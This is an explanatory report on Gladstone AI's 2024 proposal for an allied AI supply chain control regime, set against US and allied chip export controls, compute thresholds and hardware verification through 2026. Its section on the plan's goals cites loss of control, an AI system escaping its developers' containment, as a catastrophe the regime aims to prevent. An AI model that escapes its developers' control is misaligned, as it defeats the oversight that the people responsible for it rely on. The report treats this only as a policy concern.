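# Gladstone AI's Proposal for an AI Supply Chain Control Regime

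## What did Gladstone AI propose, and where does the supply chain regime fit?

The AI Supply Chain Control Regime (ASCCR) is a proposal for the United States, its allies and its partners to jointly limit the spread of advanced AI technology. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, proposed it in *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the US State Department commissioned and that came out in March 2024. The regime is the last item in a long plan, and its public description is very brief. *Defense in Depth* calls for a regime "with allies and partners to limit the proliferation of advanced AI technologies", and its executive summary gives no further detail. "Proliferation" is a term from nuclear arms control, where it means the spread of weapons, or the means to make them, to more states and groups.

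The idea depends on how concentrated the chip industry is. A few firms in a few countries make nearly all the chips that advanced AI needs, and nearly all the machines that make those chips. If the governments of those countries acted together, they would have considerable influence over who can build the most capable AI systems.

### Compute, chips and export controls

To train an AI model, a developer runs a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that run. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times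 as much.

More compute has tended to mean more capable models. In *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, an earlier Gladstone document for the State Department, Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) found that the compute behind leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and identified this growth as the main driver of the field's progress. This link makes compute attractive to regulators. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, whereas they know how much compute a training run will take before it starts.

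Compute also comes from physical objects, and making those objects takes many steps. In the example of a typical Nvidia accelerator (a chip specialised for AI arithmetic) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia controls the architecture, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may make the processor, one of three firms supplies the memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble the finished system. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled 2025 market figures for each step:

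| Stage | What happens there | Who dominates it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Engineers lay out the chip's circuits | Three firms, 74% |
| Lithography | Extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest circuits onto silicon | ASML of the Netherlands, 100% of the machines |
| Fabrication | Factories turn silicon wafers into processors | Taiwan, 92% of leading-edge production |
| Memory | Manufacturers stack fast memory to sit beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the entire market |
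| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory into one working part | TSMC, about 90% |
| Finished accelerators | Data centre owners buy the chips | One firm, about 86% |
| Cloud | Data centre owners rent out computing power | Three firms, 63% |

The supply chain is less concentrated closer to the user. By Akimitsu's count, no provider of leading AI models had even a fifth of usage in July 2026, so a government would face a dozen suppliers if it wanted to control the models, but only one company if it wanted to control the lithography machines. Belfield writes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

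Governments usually act on such a chain through export controls, national rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The main American export controls are the Export Administration Regulations. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, rank them among the most promising powers the US government could use over advanced AI without new legislation.

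An American rule on its own has limits, however. Chips from three American firms, Nvidia, Google and Amazon, made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by the American Action Forum, a US policy institute. But much of the manufacturing happens outside the United States. An article from the MIT Center for International Studies concludes that Washington cannot slow China's progress substantially without the cooperation of allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Gladstone's one-line description includes "allies and partners" for the same reason.

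### Who commissioned the report, and what is public

Gladstone's founders include two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had earlier run an AI start-up. They began briefing US officials on AI risk in 2021. According to their account in TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, officials tended to agree that the risks were serious but say that another department was responsible. In late 2021 they found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose staff deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, which was dated November 2022 and worth $250,000, according to public records. Having this bureau as a client probably helps explain why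 so much of the plan, including its international inspectors and club of suppliers, resembles nuclear diplomacy.

The third author, Mark Beall, was a former Defense Department official who had been Gladstone's chief executive. The three worked on the plan for thirteen months and spoke to more than 200 people: officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud providers, security and computing experts, AI safety organisations, and staff at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that they also held workshops where weapons specialists from across the US government looked for weak points in the draft recommendations. Edouard Harris recalled in 2025 that the team had faced considerable resistance behind the scenes to printing words such as "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly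 all tasks).

Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and released it on 11 March. The US government paid for the report, but a disclaimer on the first page attributes the views to the authors and states that they do not reflect those of the State Department or the government. The department did not answer when TIME asked what the bureau had decided about monitoring AI.

Two of Gladstone's documents are public, the executive summary of the plan and the 128-page survey, which the company submitted in November 2023. Gladstone sent the full plan, which is 247 pages according to TIME, to people who asked for it. The summary is a first-hand source for the plan's structure and for what each new institution would do. The public knows most of the specific numbers and legal details second-hand, from TIME, which obtained the report before publication, and from readers such as the AI writer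 Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a long review.

### The five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues want to prevent two kinds of catastrophe. The first is weaponisation, in which someone uses AI for, say, a biological or cyber attack. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developers' efforts to contain it. They argue that the spread of AI capabilities makes both more likely, which is why supply chain controls appear throughout the plan. The plan has five "lines of effort" (LOEs).

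LOE1 covers executive branch action over the next one to three years. The administration would create an AI Observatory to monitor the field, impose interim safety rules on developers, and form an interagency task force to oversee those rules. It would also place controls, including export controls, on the advanced AI supply chain. Gladstone AI starts with these steps for speed, because it fears that events would overtake an ordinary policy process before its results took effect.

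Under LOE2, the government would prepare by training its officials, agreeing on warning signs of an AI emergency and writing contingency plans for particular scenarios. Under LOE3, it would fund AI safety research, including research on AGI, and develop technical standards.

LOE4 requires legislation from Congress and has a time horizon of four years or more. Congress would replace the interim rules with a permanent licensing agency and a law establishing civil and criminal liability for harm from AI. The law could also define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Planners working on LOE2's contingency plans would determine how much warning the government needs, and the agency would set its limits to match. Both would rely on the AI breakout timeline, which is the time an actor would need to train a model of a given capability from scratch.

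LOE5 would extend the domestic system internationally. Diplomats would build agreement on the risks, write the safeguards into international law, set up an inspection agency and, with allies and partners, establish the ASCCR. Gladstone AI's concern here is an arms race, since more countries may try to gather the resources for their own advanced AI as the parts of the supply chain spread.

The plan includes supply chain controls at both its start and its end. The controls in LOE1 are American, and the executive branch could impose them quickly. They are meant to buy time and, in the summary's words, "preserve U.S. government flexibility" while the risks remain hard to predict. According to VentureBeat, the United States would use its existing control over the supply chain at this stage to make sure that people around the world use cloud services, models and hardware safely. The ASCCR would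 be a joint arrangement among several governments, and the plan places the international stage after the domestic legal system. The summary gives no date for the ASCCR. LOE5 includes both near-term diplomacy and longer-term measures, without placing the regime in either group.

### Licensing, verification and denial

The permanent system would have three institutions. The Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) would be the American regulator, with the power to make rules for advanced AI and license its development and deployment. The International AI Agency (IAIA) would monitor and verify states' compliance with agreed safeguards. The ASCCR would keep advanced AI technology, especially chips, from spreading beyond the participating countries' control.

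A company in the United States that wanted to train a very large model would apply to FAISA. If the company were in another country that had accepted the safeguards, national authorities would deal with it, and the IAIA would check that they were doing so. If it were in a country that had refused the safeguards, neither agency would have much power over it, and the remaining option would be to deny it the chips. This is one reading of the summary, which describes the institutions only briefly and does not explain how they would share information or settle disputes.

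Belfield's paper, from later in 2024, has almost the same parts as Gladstone's proposal and links them explicitly. It proposes domestic regulation, an agency also called the IAIA, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if the IAIA had certified its regulation. Making chip access conditional in this way would give states an incentive to accept inspection. Gladstone's summary contains no such condition. Belfield's IAIA would also have a double mandate, modelled on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, to spread the benefits of AI and check on safety. In the summary, Gladstone's version has only the safety role, so a country outside the alliance would have less reason to join.

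Gladstone AI calls its recommendations "semi-flexible" and does not insist on new bodies. It notes that existing US government offices could take on some of the functions, and gives LOE5 as an example.

### The example compute tiers

FAISA would need some way to decide which models require a licence. The full report contains a worked example that sorts models into four tiers, mainly by training compute, with boundaries at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. By Mowshowitz's account, the example works roughly as follows:

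- From 10^23 FLOP, a developer would have to run its model through MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A score of 70 percent would move the model up a tier, whatever its compute.
- From 10^24 FLOP, the authors regard a leak of the model's weights as irreversible and as a possible national security risk. Developers would have to guard the weights closely and presumably could not publish them.
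- From 10^25 FLOP, nobody could train the model at all for the time being, because the authors consider the risk of losing control too high.

TIME describes the same structure as two thresholds. Companies would need the government's permission to train and deploy a model above the lower one, and training a model above the higher one would be illegal. The agency could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety came in, or lower the threshold if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities.

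These numbers are low. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it over the top boundary a year before Gladstone published. TIME places the example ceiling just above GPT-4, which doesn't quite match Belfield's estimate, though outside estimates of a model's compute are rough. Belfield gives 10^26 FLOP as the emerging international standard in 2024. That figure triggered extra scrutiny, whereas Gladstone's example would have banned training at a tenth of it.

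Edouard Harris wrote in the comments on Mowshowitz's review that all the numerical thresholds were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", correcting the many readers who had taken the tiers for Gladstone's actual demands. He explained that the numbers were meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of limits, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date because the field moves so fast. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but replied that people would treat such numbers as a proposal anyway.

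The published summary supports Harris. It presents the licensing scheme as an "example regulatory regime", designed so that, under worst-case assumptions, an actor would need 18 months to train a model equal to GPT-4. Gladstone AI says in the summary that it expects regulators to choose their own thresholds and keep revising them. It does stand by the method, in which the government first decides how much warning it wants and then uses that to set a limit on compute.

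## How would the regime limit the spread of advanced AI?

The regime would make it hard for anyone outside it to get chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. A developer cut off from them could still hire researchers, gather data and read published papers, but would not have the chips for a large training run. Gladstone AI set out this part of the plan in section 5.5 of the full report. Neither TIME's account nor Mowshowitz's review explains how a country would join, how members would vote or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

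### From chipmaking machines to training runs

Section 5.5.2 lists the countries with important parts of the AI supply chain. According to Mowshowitz, most of them are American allies, including Israel, but the United Arab Emirates also appears. Few governments would need to agree on controls for chipmaking equipment. The American Action Forum estimates that the United States accounted for 41 percent of that industry's value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each. Three of the five largest suppliers are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron), and the fifth is ASML. For processors and fast memory, Taiwan and South Korea would also have to take part.

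These countries could withhold from an outsider both the machines it would need to build advanced chip factories and the finished chips themselves. The controls would also have to cover cloud services, because a company can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet without importing them. The outsider would then have only the chips it already owned, those it could smuggle and whatever its own industry could produce.

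Members would also have to restrain their own developers, or the controls would move the most dangerous training runs into friendly countries. By Mowshowitz's account, Gladstone ultimately wants a treaty that applies its proposed American compute limits everywhere, enforced through cloud provider reporting and hardware tracking. Gladstone saw benefits in even closer monitoring but decided against it, fearing that intrusive rules would push other countries to build their own supply chains.

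### Why the plan targets hardware

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, and a government could in principle restrict any of them. Gladstone AI proposed restricting computing power. According to TIME, the company argued that regulating the spread of high-end chips might do more than any other measure to keep the world safe from AI in the long run.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect it, because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold it, and regulators can count it in chips or FLOP. Data and algorithms are much harder to control in these ways because a copy costs almost nothing and can be sent across a border in seconds.

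Published models are even harder to control. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the built-in safeguards with some further training, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with downloadable weights. Edouard Harris told TIME that after a dangerous release "all you can do is just take the damage". Mowshowitz writes that Gladstone AI concludes in section 5.5.1 that controls on the distribution or use of open data and open models do not work, which leaves only the option of not releasing them. So Gladstone AI also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail terms for violations.

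Hardware controls have a similar problem. A government can stop the next shipment, but it can't take back chips or factories that have already reached another country. Gladstone AI treats this as a reason to act early, while the allies still have something to withhold.

### What cloud providers can report

To bill its customers, a cloud company already collects much of what a regulator would need, including what kind of chips each customer used, how they were arranged, how many hours they ran and how much electricity they used. Ansari, who rated 20 proposed mechanisms for technical readiness, considers these records usable today. Software can also estimate from such data whether a customer is training a model. In published tests, it recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to avoid detection.

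A customer might not find it very hard to hide a training run, since they could split it among several providers so that none of them saw anything unusual. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which a developer could disguise that run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Providers would have to compare records to notice the pattern. A company with its own data centre would not appear in any provider's records.

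The legal basis for controlling remote access to chips is also weak. An American executive order of October 2023 called for cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers' identities (CNAS 2026). American export rules have traditionally covered the movement of goods, and "a remote login is not a shipment", as the technology site Gear Live put it. Chinese companies can legally buy access to advanced chips through foreign cloud providers, and they do so openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

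The US government has started to close this gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled chips, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Senate had not voted on its version by the summer. A Commerce Department rule on sales of certain chips to China, also from January, is closer to Gladstone AI's proposal. It requires exporters to identify their customers' remote users in listed countries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Fenwick, another law firm, adds that exporters must verify that cloud users will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the department doesn't know about. CNAS notes that the department released a Remote Access Rule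 in November.

### What chips can report about themselves

Gladstone AI also wanted the government to explore granting export licences only for chips with built-in technology that could show whether someone was using them in a large training run. A regulator could then enforce a cap on training even in data centres its inspectors could not enter.

As of 2026, it is much easier to find out where a chip is than what it is doing. A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second must come from less than 300 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the area. Ansari rates the software version of this method as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of under $1 million to set up and run a network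 of several dozen servers for several years. The method's weak point is the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

Congress is considering a requirement of this kind in the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill. The act would make exporters verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or location signals. The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's own representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026)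 objects that the bill allows merely "periodic" inspections, which would give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors came. Even a strict version would show only whether chips had been diverted, not what anyone had trained on them.

Measuring how much computation a chip does is harder. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models when Gladstone published, already contains counters that track its arithmetic, but they were designed for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. A meter that a hostile owner could not falsify would need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started now, regulators would have working meters in most data centres in the early to mid-2030s.

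A regulator would then have to add up the work of thousands of chips and distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre would keep a register of its jobs, inspectors would re-run a sample of them, and the operator would show that its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. However, the inspectors would need a computing facility that both sides trusted not to leak secrets.

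They also discuss restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow outside connection would be enough for answering users' questions but not for taking part in a large training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology. But developers are learning to train with less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have already used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents.

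None of this has to be impossible to defeat. Ansari argues that even a state with an advanced laboratory could not afford to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and that regulators should aim to make tampering leave evidence, as nuclear inspectors do. But Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of methods they reviewed need years of research. In the meantime, inspectors can visit data centres and count chips if the host country lets them in. A country that had refused the safeguards probably wouldn't, so the regime would have to limit how many chips that country could get instead.

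### The breakout timeline

Gladstone AI uses the AI breakout timeline, which it measures against the current state of the art, to consider how tight the limit would have to be. The idea resembles "breakout time" in nuclear diplomacy, which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Gladstone's example target was 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4.

A simple calculation shows what such a target means in chips. It is an illustration, not Gladstone's own model:

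time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, an H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and utilisation is 40 percent. Each chip then does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^22 in 18 months. Training GPT-4 in that time would therefore take about 1,100 chips. To meet the target, the regime would have to keep every unlicensed actor below this number.

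Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute. Tencent's 15,000 rented chips could do the same job in about six weeks, even if each were no faster than an H100.

### What happens when algorithms improve

The calculation treats the compute needed for a GPT-4 equivalent as fixed, but it falls every year as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic. An older forecast by CNAS gives a sense of the rate. It projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train models with about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and that better algorithms would make this worth about a million times as much. Algorithms would therefore contribute a factor of 1,000. Over five to nine years, that works out at a two- to fourfold improvement each year. If the compute needed drops threefold a year, the example changes as follows:

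| Years elapsed | Compute for a GPT-4 equivalent | H100s needed to finish in 18 months | Time needed with 1,100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,100 | 18 months |
| 1 | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 370 | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 125 | 2 months |
| 3 | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 40 | 3 weeks |

A regulator would have to cut the permitted number of chips by two thirds every year to preserve the 18 months. After three years the limit would be about 40 H100s, which fit into five ordinary AI servers. Faster chips would lower the limit further. No export control could reliably keep that little hardware away from a determined buyer.

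According to TIME, Gladstone AI conceded that limiting the spread of advanced AI through compute "could ultimately become impractical" as algorithms improve. The company suggested that the new federal agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but admitted that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unfeasible.

Mowshowitz reports that Gladstone AI worried about research outside the major labs and mentioned FlashAttention, DPO and AutoGPT. FlashAttention speeds up a central step in language models by moving less data in and out of memory, DPO is a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences, and AutoGPT is a program that lets a model work through a long task on its own. Such research would be difficult to control because people can do it without a giant data centre. The agency would have to police papers and code from a great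 many researchers, whereas licensing training runs involves a few companies, and the agency would have no authority over researchers abroad. A cap on compute would also make efficiency research more valuable, because a developer that can't use more chips has to get more out of the ones it has.

Developers can get around a compute limit without new algorithms. Ansari describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and gets comparable abilities with far less compute. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. The breakout timeline counts only training from scratch, so it leaves out all three methods.

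The example target no longer limits access to models at GPT-4's level, because anyone can now download an open model that surpasses GPT-4 instead of training one.

Chips still matter a great deal for the current state of the art, which is what Gladstone's definition refers to. With the same 1,100 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about seven years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed that amount by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A published algorithmic improvement helps a developer with a hundred thousand chips as well as one with a thousand, so better algorithms alone don't let the smaller developer catch up. Limits on hardware can keep an outsider behind the leaders for as long as the leaders keep adding compute, but they can't keep a particular ability out of reach permanently. That lag is valuable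 in itself if the main danger is an adversary having the best model in the world, but if the danger is a specific ability, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, the controls only delay its spread from the first lab to many others.

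## How does it compare with the export controls that governments have adopted?

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan were already restricting sales to China's chip industry when Gladstone AI published its plan in March 2024. Each acted under its own law, with no joint institution and no common list of what to restrict. Since then, American officials and lawmakers have put forward larger schemes, some of which resemble parts of the ASCCR, though the resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced them. The record gives some idea of how such a regime would fare.

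### The controls in place in March 2024

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making advanced chips, to China. Its default was to refuse applications, so the requirement amounted to a ban. But the first version covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections but nearly the same computing speed as the restricted chips. In October 2023 the department extended the rules to such chips and to more chipmaking equipment.

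By then Chinese companies had bought many of the chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. R1 was so much better than investors expected that the Nasdaq share index fell 3.1 percent in a day.

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, reportedly as part of a deal with the United States. Japan began enforcing its rules in July and the Netherlands in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

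The existing international bodies could not have produced these controls. The main one for goods with both civilian and military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of items that each will control. All members, including Russia, must consent to an addition. They can usually add items only once a year, and the process can take three years. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any particular state, so the members could not have written a control aimed at China even if they had all wanted one.

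### How American law applies to foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that may never have been in the United States. American law can apply to an item that a foreign company makes directly from American technology or software, or with equipment that is itself a product of that technology. For example, TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan but uses American machines, so the US government can forbid it from supplying a particular Chinese customer.

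In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened the rule to cover foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. The rule counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, which according to CSIS covers effectively every chip. A South Korean toolmaker selling to China from South Korea could need the US government's permission.

The United States can legally act alone to do much of what the ASCCR would do, but it depends on allies to make the rules work. American officials can't search a Dutch factory or open Japanese customs files without help from those governments. Their main threat against a foreign company is to cut it off from American technology, but doing that to a company like ASML would damage a supply chain that American chip designers need. Foreign suppliers can also try to redesign their products to avoid American parts. After the October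 2022 controls, one US official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

### What allies' laws allow

CSIS compared US export control powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All of these allies can require export licences for chips and equipment they list, even if no international body has listed them. The Dutch government used a clause in EU law that lets member states control goods on public security grounds. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law to control 23 types of equipment.

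US allies' other powers are much narrower than those of the United States, which keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive controlled goods. EU countries have no equivalent and must use sanctions law instead, and Japan's list covers only companies involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The United States also forbids its citizens to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with equipment that has no American content. Allies restrict such help under their export laws only when it concerns weapons of mass destruction, although South Korea and Taiwan have other laws against passing chip technology to China. No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule.

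Japan encountered this last gap in 2019, when it tightened licensing for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal. If a member of the ASCCR had the same laws, its companies could do this with chipmaking equipment.

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 covered items outside the Wassenaar lists, although a later CSIS article, *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), states that the two governments cannot control such items. The earlier study is therefore more convincing on this point. It concludes that weak laws explain only part of the gap between allied and American controls, and that enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter.

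### The Diffusion Framework and what replaced it

In January 2025, during its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted all countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy AI chips largely without limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or more under special arrangements.

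The framework also included the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers could still publish weights for anyone to download. Gladstone's example tiers were much stricter on both training and publication.

This framework was closer to the ASCCR than any other measure the US government has adopted. It covered nearly every country, and it cited dangerous uses of AI as well as competition with China. But American officials wrote it alone, and they left several EU members, including Poland and Portugal, out of the top group. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Officials objected to the burden on American companies and to the diplomatic harm of giving dozens of countries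 second-tier status.

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for new "plurilateral" controls on AI technology, meaning controls that a group of willing countries agree on. This sounds like the ASCCR, but the plan also said the government should use the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that sold China what American companies were not allowed to sell it.

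The voluntary side of this policy is Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Australia. It covers minerals and energy as well as chips and data centres. Its signatories promise to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology, but the declaration does not bind them to common export rules.

Meanwhile, the administration loosened its own controls. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Licences remain possible, but Nvidia has stopped selling H200s in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip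 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Press reports in March 2026 described a draft rule that would restore worldwide licensing of AI chips, but the measures closest to becoming law in December 2026 come from Congress.

### The MATCH Act

In July 2026 lawmakers moved three chip measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One is the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

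The MATCH Act deals with allies, and it is the nearest thing in current American politics to a supply chain regime. As introduced in the House in April 2026, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days, US agencies would list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot match, and the factories that should not receive it.
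2. American diplomats would ask every allied country that makes such equipment to ban its sale to those countries and to stop supplying and servicing the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, the agencies would either certify that all the allies had complied or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. For equipment from the countries named, the United States would impose the controls itself, by claiming jurisdiction over the machines or by restricting the American parts in them.

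The United States could lift its rules for an ally that later adopted equivalent ones, and the whole act would expire after five years. Negotiators have since softened the part on servicing. The original text would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Faisal reports that the company could now do so with American permission.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on 22 April. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls this a significant endorsement. As of 5 December 2026, none of the measures is law.

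| Measure | Who decides | Who is bound | What it covers | Stated aim | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCCR (proposed 2024) | Participating governments | Not specified in the summary | Advanced AI technologies, especially chips | Prevent catastrophe from weaponised or uncontrolled AI | Not specified in the summary |
| US controls (since 2022) | US Commerce Department | American companies and many foreign ones | Chips, equipment, technical help | Hold back China's military and AI industry | Licences, Entity List |
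| Dutch and Japanese controls (since 2023) | Each government | Its own exporters | Chipmaking equipment | National and public security | National licences |
| Diffusion Framework (2025, rescinded) | US Commerce Department | Chip exporters and AI developers | Chips, closed weights above 10^26 FLOP | Keep the American lead and limit dangerous uses | Licences, country caps |
| Pax Silica (since 2025) | Signatories | Nobody, legally | Minerals, energy, chips, data centres | Economic security | None |
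| MATCH Act (pending) | Congress and US agencies | Allied and American toolmakers | Equipment, parts, servicing | Protect the American and allied lead in chips | US jurisdiction over allies that do not comply |

The difference in aims affects who has to accept limits. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary behind the early controls, said of China in 2023: "No way are we going to let them catch up." Opening a hearing in December 2026, Scott said that there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A government that wants to win a race has no reason to slow its own companies. None of the adopted measures limits how large a model an American developer may train, whereas Gladstone's plan would limit both the United States and China.

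### Have allies cooperated?

Gladstone AI had some basis for assuming that allies would join the United States in controlling exports. The Dutch government criticised American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own that year and has tightened them several times since (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). However, the allies' controls came late and covered less than the American ones. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not presume that export licence applications should be refused. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told senators that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China items and services that their American competitors could not.

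The MATCH Act has made relations much worse. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that it went "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

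Money is part of the reason. ASML earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in 2025, according to CSIS, and expects about 20 percent in 2026. Allies also risk Chinese retaliation. In 2025, partly under American pressure, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

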